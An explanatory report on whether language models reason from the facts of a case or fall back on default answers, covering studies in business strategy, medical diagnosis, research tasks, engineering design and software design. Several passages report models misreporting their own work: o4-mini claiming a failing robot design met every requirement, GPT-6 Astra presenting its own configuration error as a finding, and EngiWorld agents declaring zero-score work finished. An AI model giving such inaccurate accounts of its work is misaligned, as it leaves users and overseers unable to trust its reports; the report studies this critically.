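### Can the same advice suit every company?

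Identical advice doesn't show that a model ignored the company unless different companies needed different advice. Suppose that differentiation suits 80% of companies, and that words like "start-up" and "conglomerate" don't reveal which ones. A consultant who always recommends differentiation will be right 80% of the time, while one who recommends it to a random 80% of clients will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the descriptions leave out the decisive facts, the best policy is therefore to give everyone the same advice.

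The 80% figure is invented, but differentiation plausibly suits more companies than cost leadership does, since a market can hold many distinctive products while only one company can have the lowest costs. The study therefore gives good evidence that models have strong preferences about strategy, but weaker evidence that those preferences lead to bad advice.

The preference for long-term goals is the most worrying because it is easy to name a fact that should override it. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen, models favoured the long term even where short-term measures might be critical for a company's survival. A paired test could describe the same company twice, once with enough cash for three years and once with enough for six weeks. Experts would first have to agree on the right advice for each version. If models still recommended long-term goals to the company with six weeks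 of cash, that would be strong evidence that they were ignoring its situation.

The names of the strategies may also influence which one the models choose. The researchers suggest that models pick up the good or bad associations that words have in business writing, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commodification" sounds outdated. The word "cooperate" had a similar effect in Ong's altered prisoner's dilemma, and models usually followed the payoffs once the moves were called X and Y. Describing each strategy only by what the company would do could show how much of the preference comes from the label.

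Questions with no facts in them produce uniform answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models and collected 127,918 answers. Of the answers that named a place to put $10,000, 98% were for an index fund, which is reasonable advice for a stranger. The 73% agreement on *Man's Search for Meaning* as the book that will change your life is harder to justify. Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer mostly led them to the same second choice, but specific details about the person's situation did change the answers. This was one person's experiment, though an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

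Another problem in business strategy is that advice that would suit each company separately can lose its value when they all follow it. Neely points out that competitors who ask the same few models the same question will get the same recommendations. A model could therefore assess each company's situation correctly and still give none of them an advantage.

### Does training on common text explain the advice?

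*Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in the journal Strategy Science, argues that models favour what people have most often written about the subject of a prompt. It ranks strategy tasks by how difficult they are for a model. Summarising a field, stating the consensus and filling in standard documents are at the easy end, and original strategies and scientific breakthroughs are at the hard end. It concludes that models cannot make breakthroughs, because breakthroughs depend on unusual combinations of words to which a model gives very low probability.

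This explains the default answers fairly well, but it doesn't establish a limit on what models can do. A proof that nobody has written before can still consist of steps that are each probable given the previous ones. Models have since proved famous open conjectures, so the article was wrong to say that they couldn't make scientific breakthroughs.

Whether language models can devise original business strategies is harder to settle. Developers have no quick way to check a strategy during training, as they do with a proof. A strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and luck affects the result, so models have much less opportunity to learn when the usual strategy is wrong.

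### Judging one business plan against another

Language models may be better at comparing specific plans than at choosing between general strategies. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* summarises two experiments by Doshi, Bell, Mirzayev and Vanneste. One used 60 business models written by AI, and the other used 60 that people had entered in a competition. Language models compared two plans from the same industry and chose which was more likely to succeed.

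Swapping the order of the plans often changed which one a model chose. The most consistent model in the first experiment, GPT-4 Turbo, picked the same plan in both orders 80.9% of the time. The least consistent in the second, GPT-3.5, did so 29.9% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 was mostly choosing by position. This inconsistency is clear evidence of a fault, even though nobody knows which businesses would have succeeded.

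However, when the researchers combined judgements from many models, prompts and assigned roles, the combined scores correlated at about 0.67 with those of human experts in both experiments. Combining the judgements would not have produced this agreement if the models had been ignoring the plans. When the researchers compared only the rankings, the correlation was 0.46 in the first experiment, about the same as for people without expertise, and 0.72 in the second.

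Combining judgements helps with some errors more than others. If each judgement has a shared bias b and independent random errors with variance σ², the average of n judgements has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

A larger n reduces the second term but not the first. Showing the plans in both orders can cancel a preference for whichever plan comes first. Asking seven models whether to differentiate would not help if all seven tend toward the same answer. Agreement with experts does not guarantee success either, since experts may also like fashionable plans. The language models in these experiments are also several years old.

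### Existing plans and average orders

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported a different preference, for the status quo. They gave 11 models nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). When asked whether to go ahead with a policy, models agreed 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that the underlying trade-off was the same in both cases.

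Some of this gap may be justified, because changing a policy costs money and the fact that a policy is already running is some evidence that it can work. A stronger test would state the cost of switching and check whether the gap disappears when that cost is zero. The models showed no clear bias on recipes or home heating, and they took regional patterns into account. They favored existing policies but also fashionable business strategies, so a general bias toward novelty or toward caution would not explain both results.

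A few business decisions have an answer that one can calculate. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one, and cannot sell the leftovers later. If a paper sells for p and costs c, the most profitable order is the quantity Q at which

P(demand ≤ Q) = (p − c) / p

Suppose a newspaper seller charges $10 per paper and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller should order 70 papers if they cost $3 each, but only 30 if they cost $7. People typically order too few in the first case and too many in the second, which brings both orders closer to the average demand of 50.

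*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found the same errors in GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model. The models also adjusted their orders to follow recent demand more than people do, which is a mistake when each day's demand is independent of the day before. They seem to default to ordering the average demand and to give too little weight to the cost of a paper. The tested models are old, but the method avoids the main difficulty of the strategy study because the correct order quantity provably changes with the facts.

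### Diagnoses that should have changed

A common disease is a sensible default diagnosis because it is more likely than a rare one. A test of whether a model reasons from the facts of a case therefore needs patients whose particular symptoms should outweigh that default. Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for sticking with a familiar solution when the problem calls for another. In 2025, Jonathan Kim and colleagues reported this effect in language models solving clinical problems.

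Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, measured it with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They selected patient records from an existing collection in which the correct disease and its closest rival had almost the same estimated probability, so that a model couldn't choose between them just by knowing which is more common. A language model then rewrote each record as the patient's own account and made a second version, replacing the findings that pointed to the original disease with findings that pointed to the rival and leaving the rest unchanged.

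The table shows how often models diagnosed the original case correctly, and how often they diagnosed both the original and the altered case correctly. The last three columns show the models' answers to the altered case, for only the pairs in which they got the original case right. The columns for correct switches and third diagnoses are derived from the published figures.

| Model | Original right | Both right | Switched correctly | Kept first diagnosis | Gave a third diagnosis |
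|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to the effect because they have learned the usual patterns too well, but the table only weakly supports this. GPT-5 kept the first diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3-32B, but it switched correctly just as often. Lingshu-7B rarely kept the first diagnosis, mainly because it often named a third disease, which doesn't show that it used the new evidence. Specialised medical training did not reliably help.

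Scores were low on the original cases, but some of these cases may not have had one clearly correct diagnosis, because the researchers selected records in which two diseases were almost equally likely. Chen and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3-32B that looked up distinguishing symptoms and drew on solved cases from the same collection, but it still got only 24.2% of pairs right.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs, and 96.1% met all the criteria, including that the cases be plausible and the diagnoses appropriate. This is good evidence that the altered cases make medical sense. But confirming a proposed diagnosis is easier than reaching one, so the check doesn't measure how often doctors would diagnose both cases correctly without knowing the intended answers.

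The same difference may help explain the models' own results. The researchers used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges when building the test, and kept a pair only if at least two of them agreed that the altered case pointed to the new disease. When the same three models had to make the diagnoses themselves, they got between 11% and 16% of pairs right. They could apparently often recognise a diagnosis that they did not reach on their own, so they seem to have had knowledge that they did not use.

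GPT-5 failed to mention the decisive symptoms in just over 35% of its errors. The researchers attribute 43% to too little analysis and 22% to reasoning that defended the wrong diagnosis. They describe the last two figures as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 did mention the symptoms, but all three add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive symptoms in nearly two-thirds of the cases it misdiagnosed. Similarly, Qwen3-32B noted the changed conditions in the altered puzzles but then reasoned without taking them into account.

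Errors were especially common for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and for early HIV infection. Both share symptoms with more common conditions such as anxiety and flu. Giving the usual diagnosis in such cases can do serious harm, even if it would be right for most patients who describe similar symptoms. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

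### Research and the first idea that comes along

Evidence on research work is more recent. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

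Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own draft may not reveal these problems.

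The failure to pass partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes tasks as models master them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. The types of mistake models make are more informative than their failure to pass.

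One of these mistakes looks a lot like a default answer. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. The cause was its own limit, although a missing answer often does mean that a model could not solve a problem. Repeating the failed runs with a higher limit would have exposed the error.

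AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two longer projects with similar problems. The agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own reviews identified many of the weaknesses that human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats to their findings instead of fixing the problems. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of knowledge or resources doesn't explain why they didn't try something else.

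Two projects are too few to show how common this is, and a habit of giving the usual answer is only one possible cause. Training may also have taught the agents to finish a task rather than start it over. Epoch's results suggest that clear instructions help, since models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. Examples alone were not always enough. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

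## Engineering and product design

Engineers can simulate or build a design to see whether it works, which is usually harder to establish for business advice. Design is also a demanding test of whether a model uses the facts, because requirements interact. Suppose a small electric robot must reach 3 metres per second and climb a 10-degree slope. A higher gear ratio gives the robot more force to climb but lowers its top speed. Many combinations of gears and wheels look reasonable, but the model has to take account of this robot's motor and weight to find one that meets both requirements.

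The robot task is one of 101 in EngDesign, the benchmark that Guo, Li and colleagues introduced in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025). The tasks cover nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control systems, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analogue circuits, robotics and signal processing.

### Designs marked by simulation

Each EngDesign task has a reference design that meets every requirement, so none of the tasks should be impossible. A model submits its reasoning and a design, such as a gear ratio or a piece of code. A program then runs a simulation suited to the task and returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log. Most tasks could be solved by many designs, but a design passes only if it meets all the requirements.

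Guo and colleagues gave each model three tries at every task. The table shows average pass rates for eight of the 12 models and settings they tested. DeepSeek-R1 cannot process images, so its figures cover only the tasks without them.

| Model | All tasks | Robotics | Control | Digital hardware | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34% | 63% | 35% | 21% | 24% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 34% | 47% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
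| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 57% | 33% | 44% | 0% |
| o1 | 29% | 50% | 24% | 41% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 27% | 36% | 38% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 33% | 17% | 33% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 20% | 40% | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 27% | 19% | 10% | 0% |

No model passed any of the five analogue circuit tasks. The figures for individual fields are rough because there are only seven mechanical tasks and ten robotics tasks.

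Most failing designs fell well short of passing. o3 averaged 49 points out of 100, and if its passing designs scored 100, its failing ones averaged about 22. Some of the low scores come from strict formatting rules, though. In one amplifier task, a stray full stop before a keyword results in a score of zero, however good the circuit is.

### From requirement to failure

The robot's motor turns at up to 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and delivers 0.3 newton metres of torque, or turning force. The design from OpenAI's o4-mini had wheels 0.15 metres across, a mass of 15 kilograms and a gear ratio of 8. The model's answer stated that the design met every requirement, but according to Guo and colleagues it did not.

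With those wheels, a gear ratio of r gives a top speed of 31.4/r metres per second, so

31.4 / r ≥ 3, which means r ≤ 10.5

On the slope, gravity and rolling resistance hold the robot back with a force of about 27.7 newtons. The motor pushes it forward with 4r newtons, so

4r ≥ 27.7, which means r ≥ 6.9

A ratio of 8 satisfies both conditions, but the task also gives the motor an efficiency of 80%. If the simulation reduces the torque to account for this loss, the push falls to 3.2r newtons and the ratio has to be at least 8.7. This would explain the failure, although Guo and colleagues do not say which requirement the design missed. A ratio of 10 would have met both conditions with or without this loss.

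o4-mini could have found a safe ratio by dividing the motor's 4,000 rpm by the 382 rpm that the wheels need, which gives the upper limit of 10.5. It divided 3,056 by 382 instead. The task never mentions 3,056, which is simply 8 times 382. The model had apparently settled on 8 already and then wrote a calculation that led back to it. Some of the chains of thought that Lehmann and colleagues collected, in which models compared rivers and mountains, looked similar.

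The rule o4-mini broke is easier to identify in another task, which involves setting the control signals of a simple processor. The prompt requires that loading a value from memory update the condition codes, which record whether the latest value was negative, zero or positive. Later instructions use these codes to determine which part of the program runs next. o4-mini switched the update off, so a program could act on an outdated value. In many common processors, loading a value leaves such codes unchanged, so the model may have followed the usual design instead of the one in the prompt.

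### What the error labels can tell us

Guo and colleagues labelled the failures of three models by hand, often giving one failure several labels. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Label | Meaning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The model lacks necessary engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Constraint violation | The design breaks a stated requirement | 31.9% | 36.0% |
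| Overreliance on prior knowledge | The model uses a textbook solution without adapting it | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Hallucination | The model invents equations, parameters or results | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Computation | The method is right but the arithmetic is wrong | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The researchers conclude that missing knowledge and violated constraints together account for roughly 55–67% of failures. A failure can have more than one label, yet each model's percentages add up to 100, so these are probably shares of the labels rather than of the failures.

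Overreliance on prior knowledge is the closest label to a default answer. In one task, o4-mini had to find the stiffest arrangement of a limited amount of material in a rectangular area. It took the textbook formula for a solid beam and adjusted the result for using a quarter of the material, without working out any arrangement. But default answers could also have caused errors with other labels. The processor error is labeled a constraint violation and a lack of knowledge, though it may have come from following the usual design. Almost any failed design violates some constraint, so the constraint violation label describes the result more than its cause.

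The knowledge label has a similar problem, because it does not separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge.

At least one published error label also looks wrong. In a control task, o4-mini divided the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, which leaves its value unchanged, but Guo and colleagues count this as an error that changes the strength of the controller. The pass rates are therefore more useful than the breakdown of causes, though an automatic check that accepts only one form of an answer can also fail a correct one.

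### Showing the model what went wrong

Guo and colleagues also let four models revise their designs over ten rounds. In each round, the prompt included the previous design, its score and the simulation log. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3's pass rate rose to almost 60%. The models still failed the analogue circuit tasks after ten rounds.

o3 could evidently repair many designs when the log showed what was wrong with them. But extra tries may help even without a log. In the main test, o3 passed 34% of its tries, and it passed all three tries on 61% of the tasks that it solved at least once. These figures imply that it solved between about 40% and 46% of the tasks at least once in three tries, with no feedback at all. Giving a model ten tries without the log would show how much the feedback itself contributes.

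Feedback also makes the test easier, because a model given a log showing that its robot is too slow doesn't have to identify the problem itself. This is a realistic way to work if a good simulation exists, but it doesn't help with a requirement that nobody thought to simulate.

### Engineering agents in 2026

Recent models know a great deal of engineering. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) found that leading models performed at a near-expert level on questions from nine engineering fields. They do much worse on design tasks.

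*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) gave agents 26 tasks, mainly involving optical devices and circuits. One device must separate four wavelengths of light using rings tuned by small heaters, but improving the separation may use more power or disturb neighbouring channels. The agents could run simulations and had a limited number of trial evaluations.

In 16 of the tasks, the agents had to create their own design. GPT-6 Astra submitted a valid design for all 16, which in the larger tasks can mean passing about 50 checks of things like geometry, wiring and heat. But only two of its designs came within 5% of every performance target. In the other ten tasks, the agents had to recreate a published device from the paper describing it. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed five of the 26 tasks, the highest number of any agent.

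These results suggest that GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits in a specification but often can't find a good enough design, which is a different weakness from giving a default answer. Some of the targets may also be very ambitious, because for the 16 open tasks the experts only had to show that a valid design exists. The ten tasks based on published devices are better evidence, since someone has already achieved the target performance. No model passed more than three of them.

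Other agents fail to notice that their work is wrong. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. On tasks that required the best design within certain constraints, 73% of runs scored zero. Across all task types, Claude Opus 5 had declared the work finished in 74% of the cases where it scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 87%. One run ended with a report that the design met all requirements, although a mounting hole did not match the circuit board it was meant for.

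Part of the difficulty was operating the software. On four of the tasks, all 28 runs failed when the agents had to pass files between prescribed programs, but 13 of 28 succeeded when the agents could choose their own tools.

*SimuVerity* (2026) tested how well language models design systems in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems and machines. About 69% of runs produced a design that Simulink could execute, but only 48% produced an acceptable engineering solution. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, 42.9.

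The software around a model also affects its results. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) has 47 tasks in which agents repeatedly propose a design, test it and revise it. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on about half of these tasks, giving full marks for a gold-medal design and less for silver or bronze. The model scored 39.1 out of 100 at first and up to 50.4 after other agents revised its prompts and tools. In a similar experiment, *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on 61 EngDesign tasks by 4.9 points. The same tasks were used to choose the revisions, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

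A robot design that works in simulation can still fail in the real world if the simulator leaves out something that matters. *RoboBuilder* (2026) tests agents' designs in both settings. A robot designed by Claude Opus 5.5 crossed a set of bumps in simulation, but the physical robot failed to cross them. Comparing video of the failure with the simulation led to a corrected simulator and a new design that crossed the real bumps.

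### ChatGPT builds a dart launcher

In October 2023, six teams of two spent 48 hours building free-standing devices to fire a foam dart as far as possible. Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues describe the contest in *ChatGPT as an inventor* (2025). Five teams were fifth-year mechanical engineering students. The sixth was two recent graduates who let ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4, make all the decisions. They built what it specified and reported the results. Each team had a budget of about $30, a well-equipped workshop and one shot in the final test.

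| Team | Final design | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | Compressed air in a plastic bottle | 37.7 m |
| ChatGPT's team | Spring in an aluminium tube | 14.8 m |
| Team 2 | Spring in an aluminium tube | 8.1 m |
| Team 1 | Compressed air in a fire extinguisher | 6.6 m |
| Team 4 | Paper plane launched by elastic bands | 5.1 m |
| Team 5 | Slingshot made of balloons | 0.1 m |

ChatGPT's first choice was compressed air, which the winning team also used. When its builders reported that their bike pump was broken and that they had no coupler to fit the valve, ChatGPT immediately suggested switching to a spring. It did not suggest making a coupler, although the workshop had 3D printers, which ChatGPT proposed using at other times.

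ChatGPT was much slower to give up on the spring. The first working version fired the dart 5 metres, and improvements increased the range to 12. When further changes stopped helping, ChatGPT recommended more testing, more practice and a more aerodynamic dart, which the rules did not allow. It proposed a different mechanism only after the organisers had the builders ask for one. The new elastic launcher reached 10 metres but fired crookedly, and with little time left the team went back to the spring.

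ChatGPT did respond to some facts of the case. When the builders said the spring bent outwards under compression, it identified the problem as buckling and told them to put the spring inside a tube. The tube became part of the final design.

One contest is weak evidence about how ChatGPT compares with engineers. Cold weather hurt the performance of Teams 1 and 5, whose designs used flexible tubing and silicone. The people who built ChatGPT's design had a year more education than the students, and they had to interpret its often vague instructions. We also cannot be sure that keeping compressed air would have helped, since one air-powered launcher came first and the other fourth.

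### Familiar designs and unsuitable ones

Ege and colleagues describe ChatGPT's continued use of the spring as design fixation, the tendency to stay with familiar solutions, which is also common among novice designers. But fixation doesn't explain why ChatGPT dropped compressed air so quickly. It may have misjudged how serious the problem was in both cases. A missing coupler is easy to fix, but a design that no longer improves after many changes may have reached its limit.

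A small detail in the prompt can also have too much influence on a design. While planning the contest, the researchers noticed that ChatGPT often favored the last machine in a list of workshop equipment. It proposed 3D printing every prototype if the list ended with a 3D printer, and laser-cutting them if it ended with a laser cutter. The order of the list has no bearing on which machine suits the job, so this amounts to an informal paired test in which an irrelevant change altered the design.

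An example had a similar effect in EngDesign. One task asks for an amplifier that needs about twenty transistors. To show the required format, the prompt includes a circuit with five transistors, and it warns that this circuit's structure is wrong for the task. The models still often produced circuits with fewer than ten transistors. o4-mini produced one with eight, and it began the circuit description with a dot after writing in its reasoning that the description must not begin with one.

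The amplifier and dart launcher examples show that whether a model's design fits the facts is a separate question from whether it is original. The small amplifier was conventional, but it was unsuitable because it could not meet the specification. The spring launcher was just as conventional and came second. More unusual ideas, such as the paper plane and the balloon slingshot, did worse, although the cold was partly responsible for the slingshot's result.

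ChatGPT's early ideas for the launcher included a slingshot, a falling weight and a spinning mechanism, but it chose to build only common types. Measuring creativity by the number of different ideas would give it credit for variety, while judging only the prototypes would make it seem unimaginative. Neither method shows whether it chose well. A paired test would be more informative, for example with strong springs in one version of the contest and only weak ones in the other.

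Asking a model for alternatives, as Ege and colleagues recommend, can get it to abandon a familiar design, but the new one may not be better. When the builders asked ChatGPT for another mechanism, the resulting elastic launcher had a shorter range and was less accurate than the spring launcher. The builders might have improved it with more time, so asking earlier could have helped.

*RoboBuilder* made four agents start from the requirements. Together they succeeded on 23 of 40 obstacle tasks, compared with 19 under the ordinary setup. No agent gained more than two tasks, and gains that small could easily be chance.

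## Software and systems design

A software design depends on facts about the organisation that will use it, as well as on facts an engineer can measure. Business rules determine what the program must allow or refuse, such as cancelling an order that has already shipped. The things the program keeps records of have life cycles, in which people create, change and eventually delete them. The expected load determines how many machines the program needs. New software also usually has to exchange data with older systems that nobody plans to replace.

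Domain-driven design starts from these facts. Developers and people who know the business agree on a vocabulary and work out which events happen and in what order. They divide the subject into areas, called bounded contexts, in which each term has one meaning. Inside each area they form aggregates, groups of data that must change together to keep a business rule true. They choose databases and make other technical decisions afterwards.

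### An order and its lines

Suppose a customer of an online shop orders three mugs and a kettle. The program stores one order with two lines, and it connects the order to the customer and each line to a product. These connections look alike on paper, but deleting the order should also delete its lines and leave the customer and the products, which other orders refer to.

Class diagrams, which show the kinds of things in a program and how they are connected, mark this difference. In a composition, a part belongs to one whole and is deleted with it, as an order's lines are. In an association, one thing only refers to another, as a line refers to its product. If a designer drew the mug as part of the order, deleting the order could remove the mug from the catalogue. Each line also needs its own record of the price. If the program used the current price instead, raising the mug's price to €15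 would change the old order's total from €76 to €85.

Now suppose the shop is a wholesaler whose staff move any goods already in production to another order when a customer cancels. The order's lines can now remain after the order is cancelled, so a composition would be wrong, even though the words "order" and "line" are the same. A composition is the default answer, and it suits most shops. Asking a model to design both versions would be a paired test.

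### Connections that are too strong or too weak

*UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (Liang, Liang and Wang, 2026) compared class diagrams by three language models with experts' diagrams of a car park, an online cinema and a question-and-answer site. The table shows how many of the experts' classes, or kinds of thing, each model included.

| Kind of class | Example | Experts | GPT-4 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
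|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the requirements | Film | 47 | 28 | 44 | 36 |
| Implied by the business | Film search | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Needed to run the system | Administrator | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The models did worst on the classes that the requirements do not mention. Experts add administrators and audit records because they know that somebody will have to run the system. But eight of the ten classes in the last row come from the online cinema, and the decision to keep audit records is partly up to the cinema's owner. A model that left them out may have overlooked an obvious need or may have kept to the stated requirements.

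The connections are more informative. Liang and colleagues checked them for the most heavily connected classes, and their counts add up to 47 errors in nine diagrams. In 17 cases a model replaced an association with something stronger, either a composition or an aggregation, which is a looser grouping whose parts can exist separately. In 16 cases it drew an association where the experts had a composition. Most of the other errors were missing connections or compositions drawn as aggregations.

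GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 erred mostly in opposite directions, whereas a single shared default would produce errors mainly in one direction. GPT-4 made associations too strong eight times and reduced compositions to associations three times. DeepSeek-R1 made associations too strong twice and reduced compositions to associations eight times. For example, it drew only an association between a question and its answers, although the experts' diagram implies that deleting the question also deletes its answers.

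The models were just as inconsistent with inheritance, which marks one class as a special kind of another. The experts used it for 18 classes in the car park, 12 in the cinema and 3 in the question-and-answer site. GPT-4 used it for no classes in the first two systems and seven in the third. In the third, both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 built hierarchies two levels deep where the experts had needed only one level. Too little inheritance can mean writing the same payment code several times, and too much makes a program harder to change.

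Liang and colleagues then had the models repair their diagrams. A checking program found faults such as unused classes and circular references, and the models fixed all of them once told where they were. The models had more trouble with wrong connections. After a series of prompts about what each type of connection means, the severity-weighted error score fell by 46% on average. DeepSeek-R1 changed the connection between the car park and its display from an association to an aggregation, which was closer to the experts' choice of a composition but still wrong. A program can find a circular reference from the diagram alone, but deciding whether a display belongs permanently to one car park requires knowledge of car parks.

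Three systems are a small sample, and the models date from 2023 to January 2025. The paper describes the diagrams as single attempts in one place and as the best of three in another, so the exact error counts deserve little weight.

### Facts withheld and facts ignored

A model has failed to reason from a constraint only if it was told about the constraint or could have inferred it. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) includes examples of such failures and of failures where the model lacked the information. The researchers wrote 30 small Java projects with requirements, class diagrams and tests, then asked seven models to write the code from different amounts of information.

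Given only the requirements, DeepSeek-R1 never passed a project's tests. This is very weak evidence about its ability to design software, because the tests use class and method names from the reference solution, which were not in the prompt. When the prompt included the class diagram, which contains those names, the pass rate on a single try was still only 3%. It rose to 54% when the prompt instead contained a code skeleton with the main methods left empty.

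Some failures with the class diagram were trivial. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one required method correctly but failed because it named the method "calculateTotalArtworkPrice" instead of "calculateTotalPrice". Other failures changed how the program worked. In a system for reviewing papers, the diagram in the prompt gave each user a list of roles, so that one person could be both an author and a reviewer. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output simplified this by making authors, reviewers and co-chairs separate kinds of user, so each person could have only one role.

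In another project, DeepSeek-R1 added code that automatically put each new application on the customer's list. This is often convenient, but in the diagram, the two records were independent, and the test also added the application to the list. The total therefore included an application for 5,500 twice and came to 11,000.

In everyday use, missing information is probably a large part of the problem. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub. Questions about design patterns, which are standard solutions to common problems, took a median of two rounds. Questions about architecture, the overall structure of a system, took a median of 11, and none ended after one. Architecture depends more on the particular project, so developers may have needed the extra rounds to supply facts about it. But the number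 of rounds doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and architecture questions may take longer just because they are bigger.

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 65 practitioners. One described uploading a project of 100 files arranged in folders and ending up with only 20 or 30, in no order. A model that makes a mistake on such a project may not have received the relevant file.

### Assembling a networked system

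Large applications often consist of microservices, small programs that communicate over a network. A container runtime starts the programs, an orchestrator assigns them to machines, an autoscaler adds copies when demand rises, and a service mesh manages the traffic between them. The choice of one of these tools can rule out some options for the others.

Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026), in *Assistants, Not Architects*, first tested whether a model knows these constraints. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to list what each of 11 software systems of this kind and 5 pieces of data-centre hardware achieves, requires and cannot work with, and to give a reference for every statement. They compared its lists with a human expert's and sorted the properties of the software systems into four groups.

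| Group | Meaning | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Gemini and the expert both listed it | 11 |
| Wrong | Gemini listed something incorrect | 20 |
| Additional | Gemini listed a correct property that the expert had left out | 14 |
| Missing | The expert listed it and Gemini did not | 22 |

Sahu and colleagues report a failure rate of 43%, close to the share of Gemini's 45 statements that were wrong (20/45, or 44%). This rate does not count Gemini's 22 omissions. The two lists together contain 47 correct properties, of which the expert listed 33 and Gemini 25. The expert's list was therefore far from complete, and Gemini's worst fault was its 20 false statements.

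Gemini's accuracy on hardware was 100%. Sahu and colleagues attribute the difference from software to the available sources. A device usually has a specification sheet, while facts about software are scattered across blogs, forums and posts that may be outdated or contradictory. When the researchers checked the references behind Gemini's errors, they found poor or incomplete sources. For instance, Gemini stated that the service mesh Linkerd cannot work with Docker, based on an obscure conflict between two specific versions.

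Most of these errors look like unreliable knowledge rather than a failure to reason from the facts. In one exception, Gemini accepted only Kubernetes as the orchestrator for one autoscaler and left out Knative, a compatible alternative that the prompt had mentioned.

In the second test, a design task, Sahu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to choose the supporting software for a hotel reservation application with 18 microservices, first giving priority to easy deployment and then to low latency (short delays). The two models' answers hardly differed, so the researchers analysed only ChatGPT's.

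When the priority was easy deployment, ChatGPT mostly copied the application's documentation. It chose Docker as the runtime, although Kubernetes has dropped direct support for Docker, so using the two together now takes extra configuration. It also ran some services on Knative and others on Kubernetes, apparently because the documentation covers Knative, when Kubernetes alone would have been simpler. When the priority was latency, ChatGPT dropped Knative and switched its service mesh, Istio, to a faster mode, but kept Docker.

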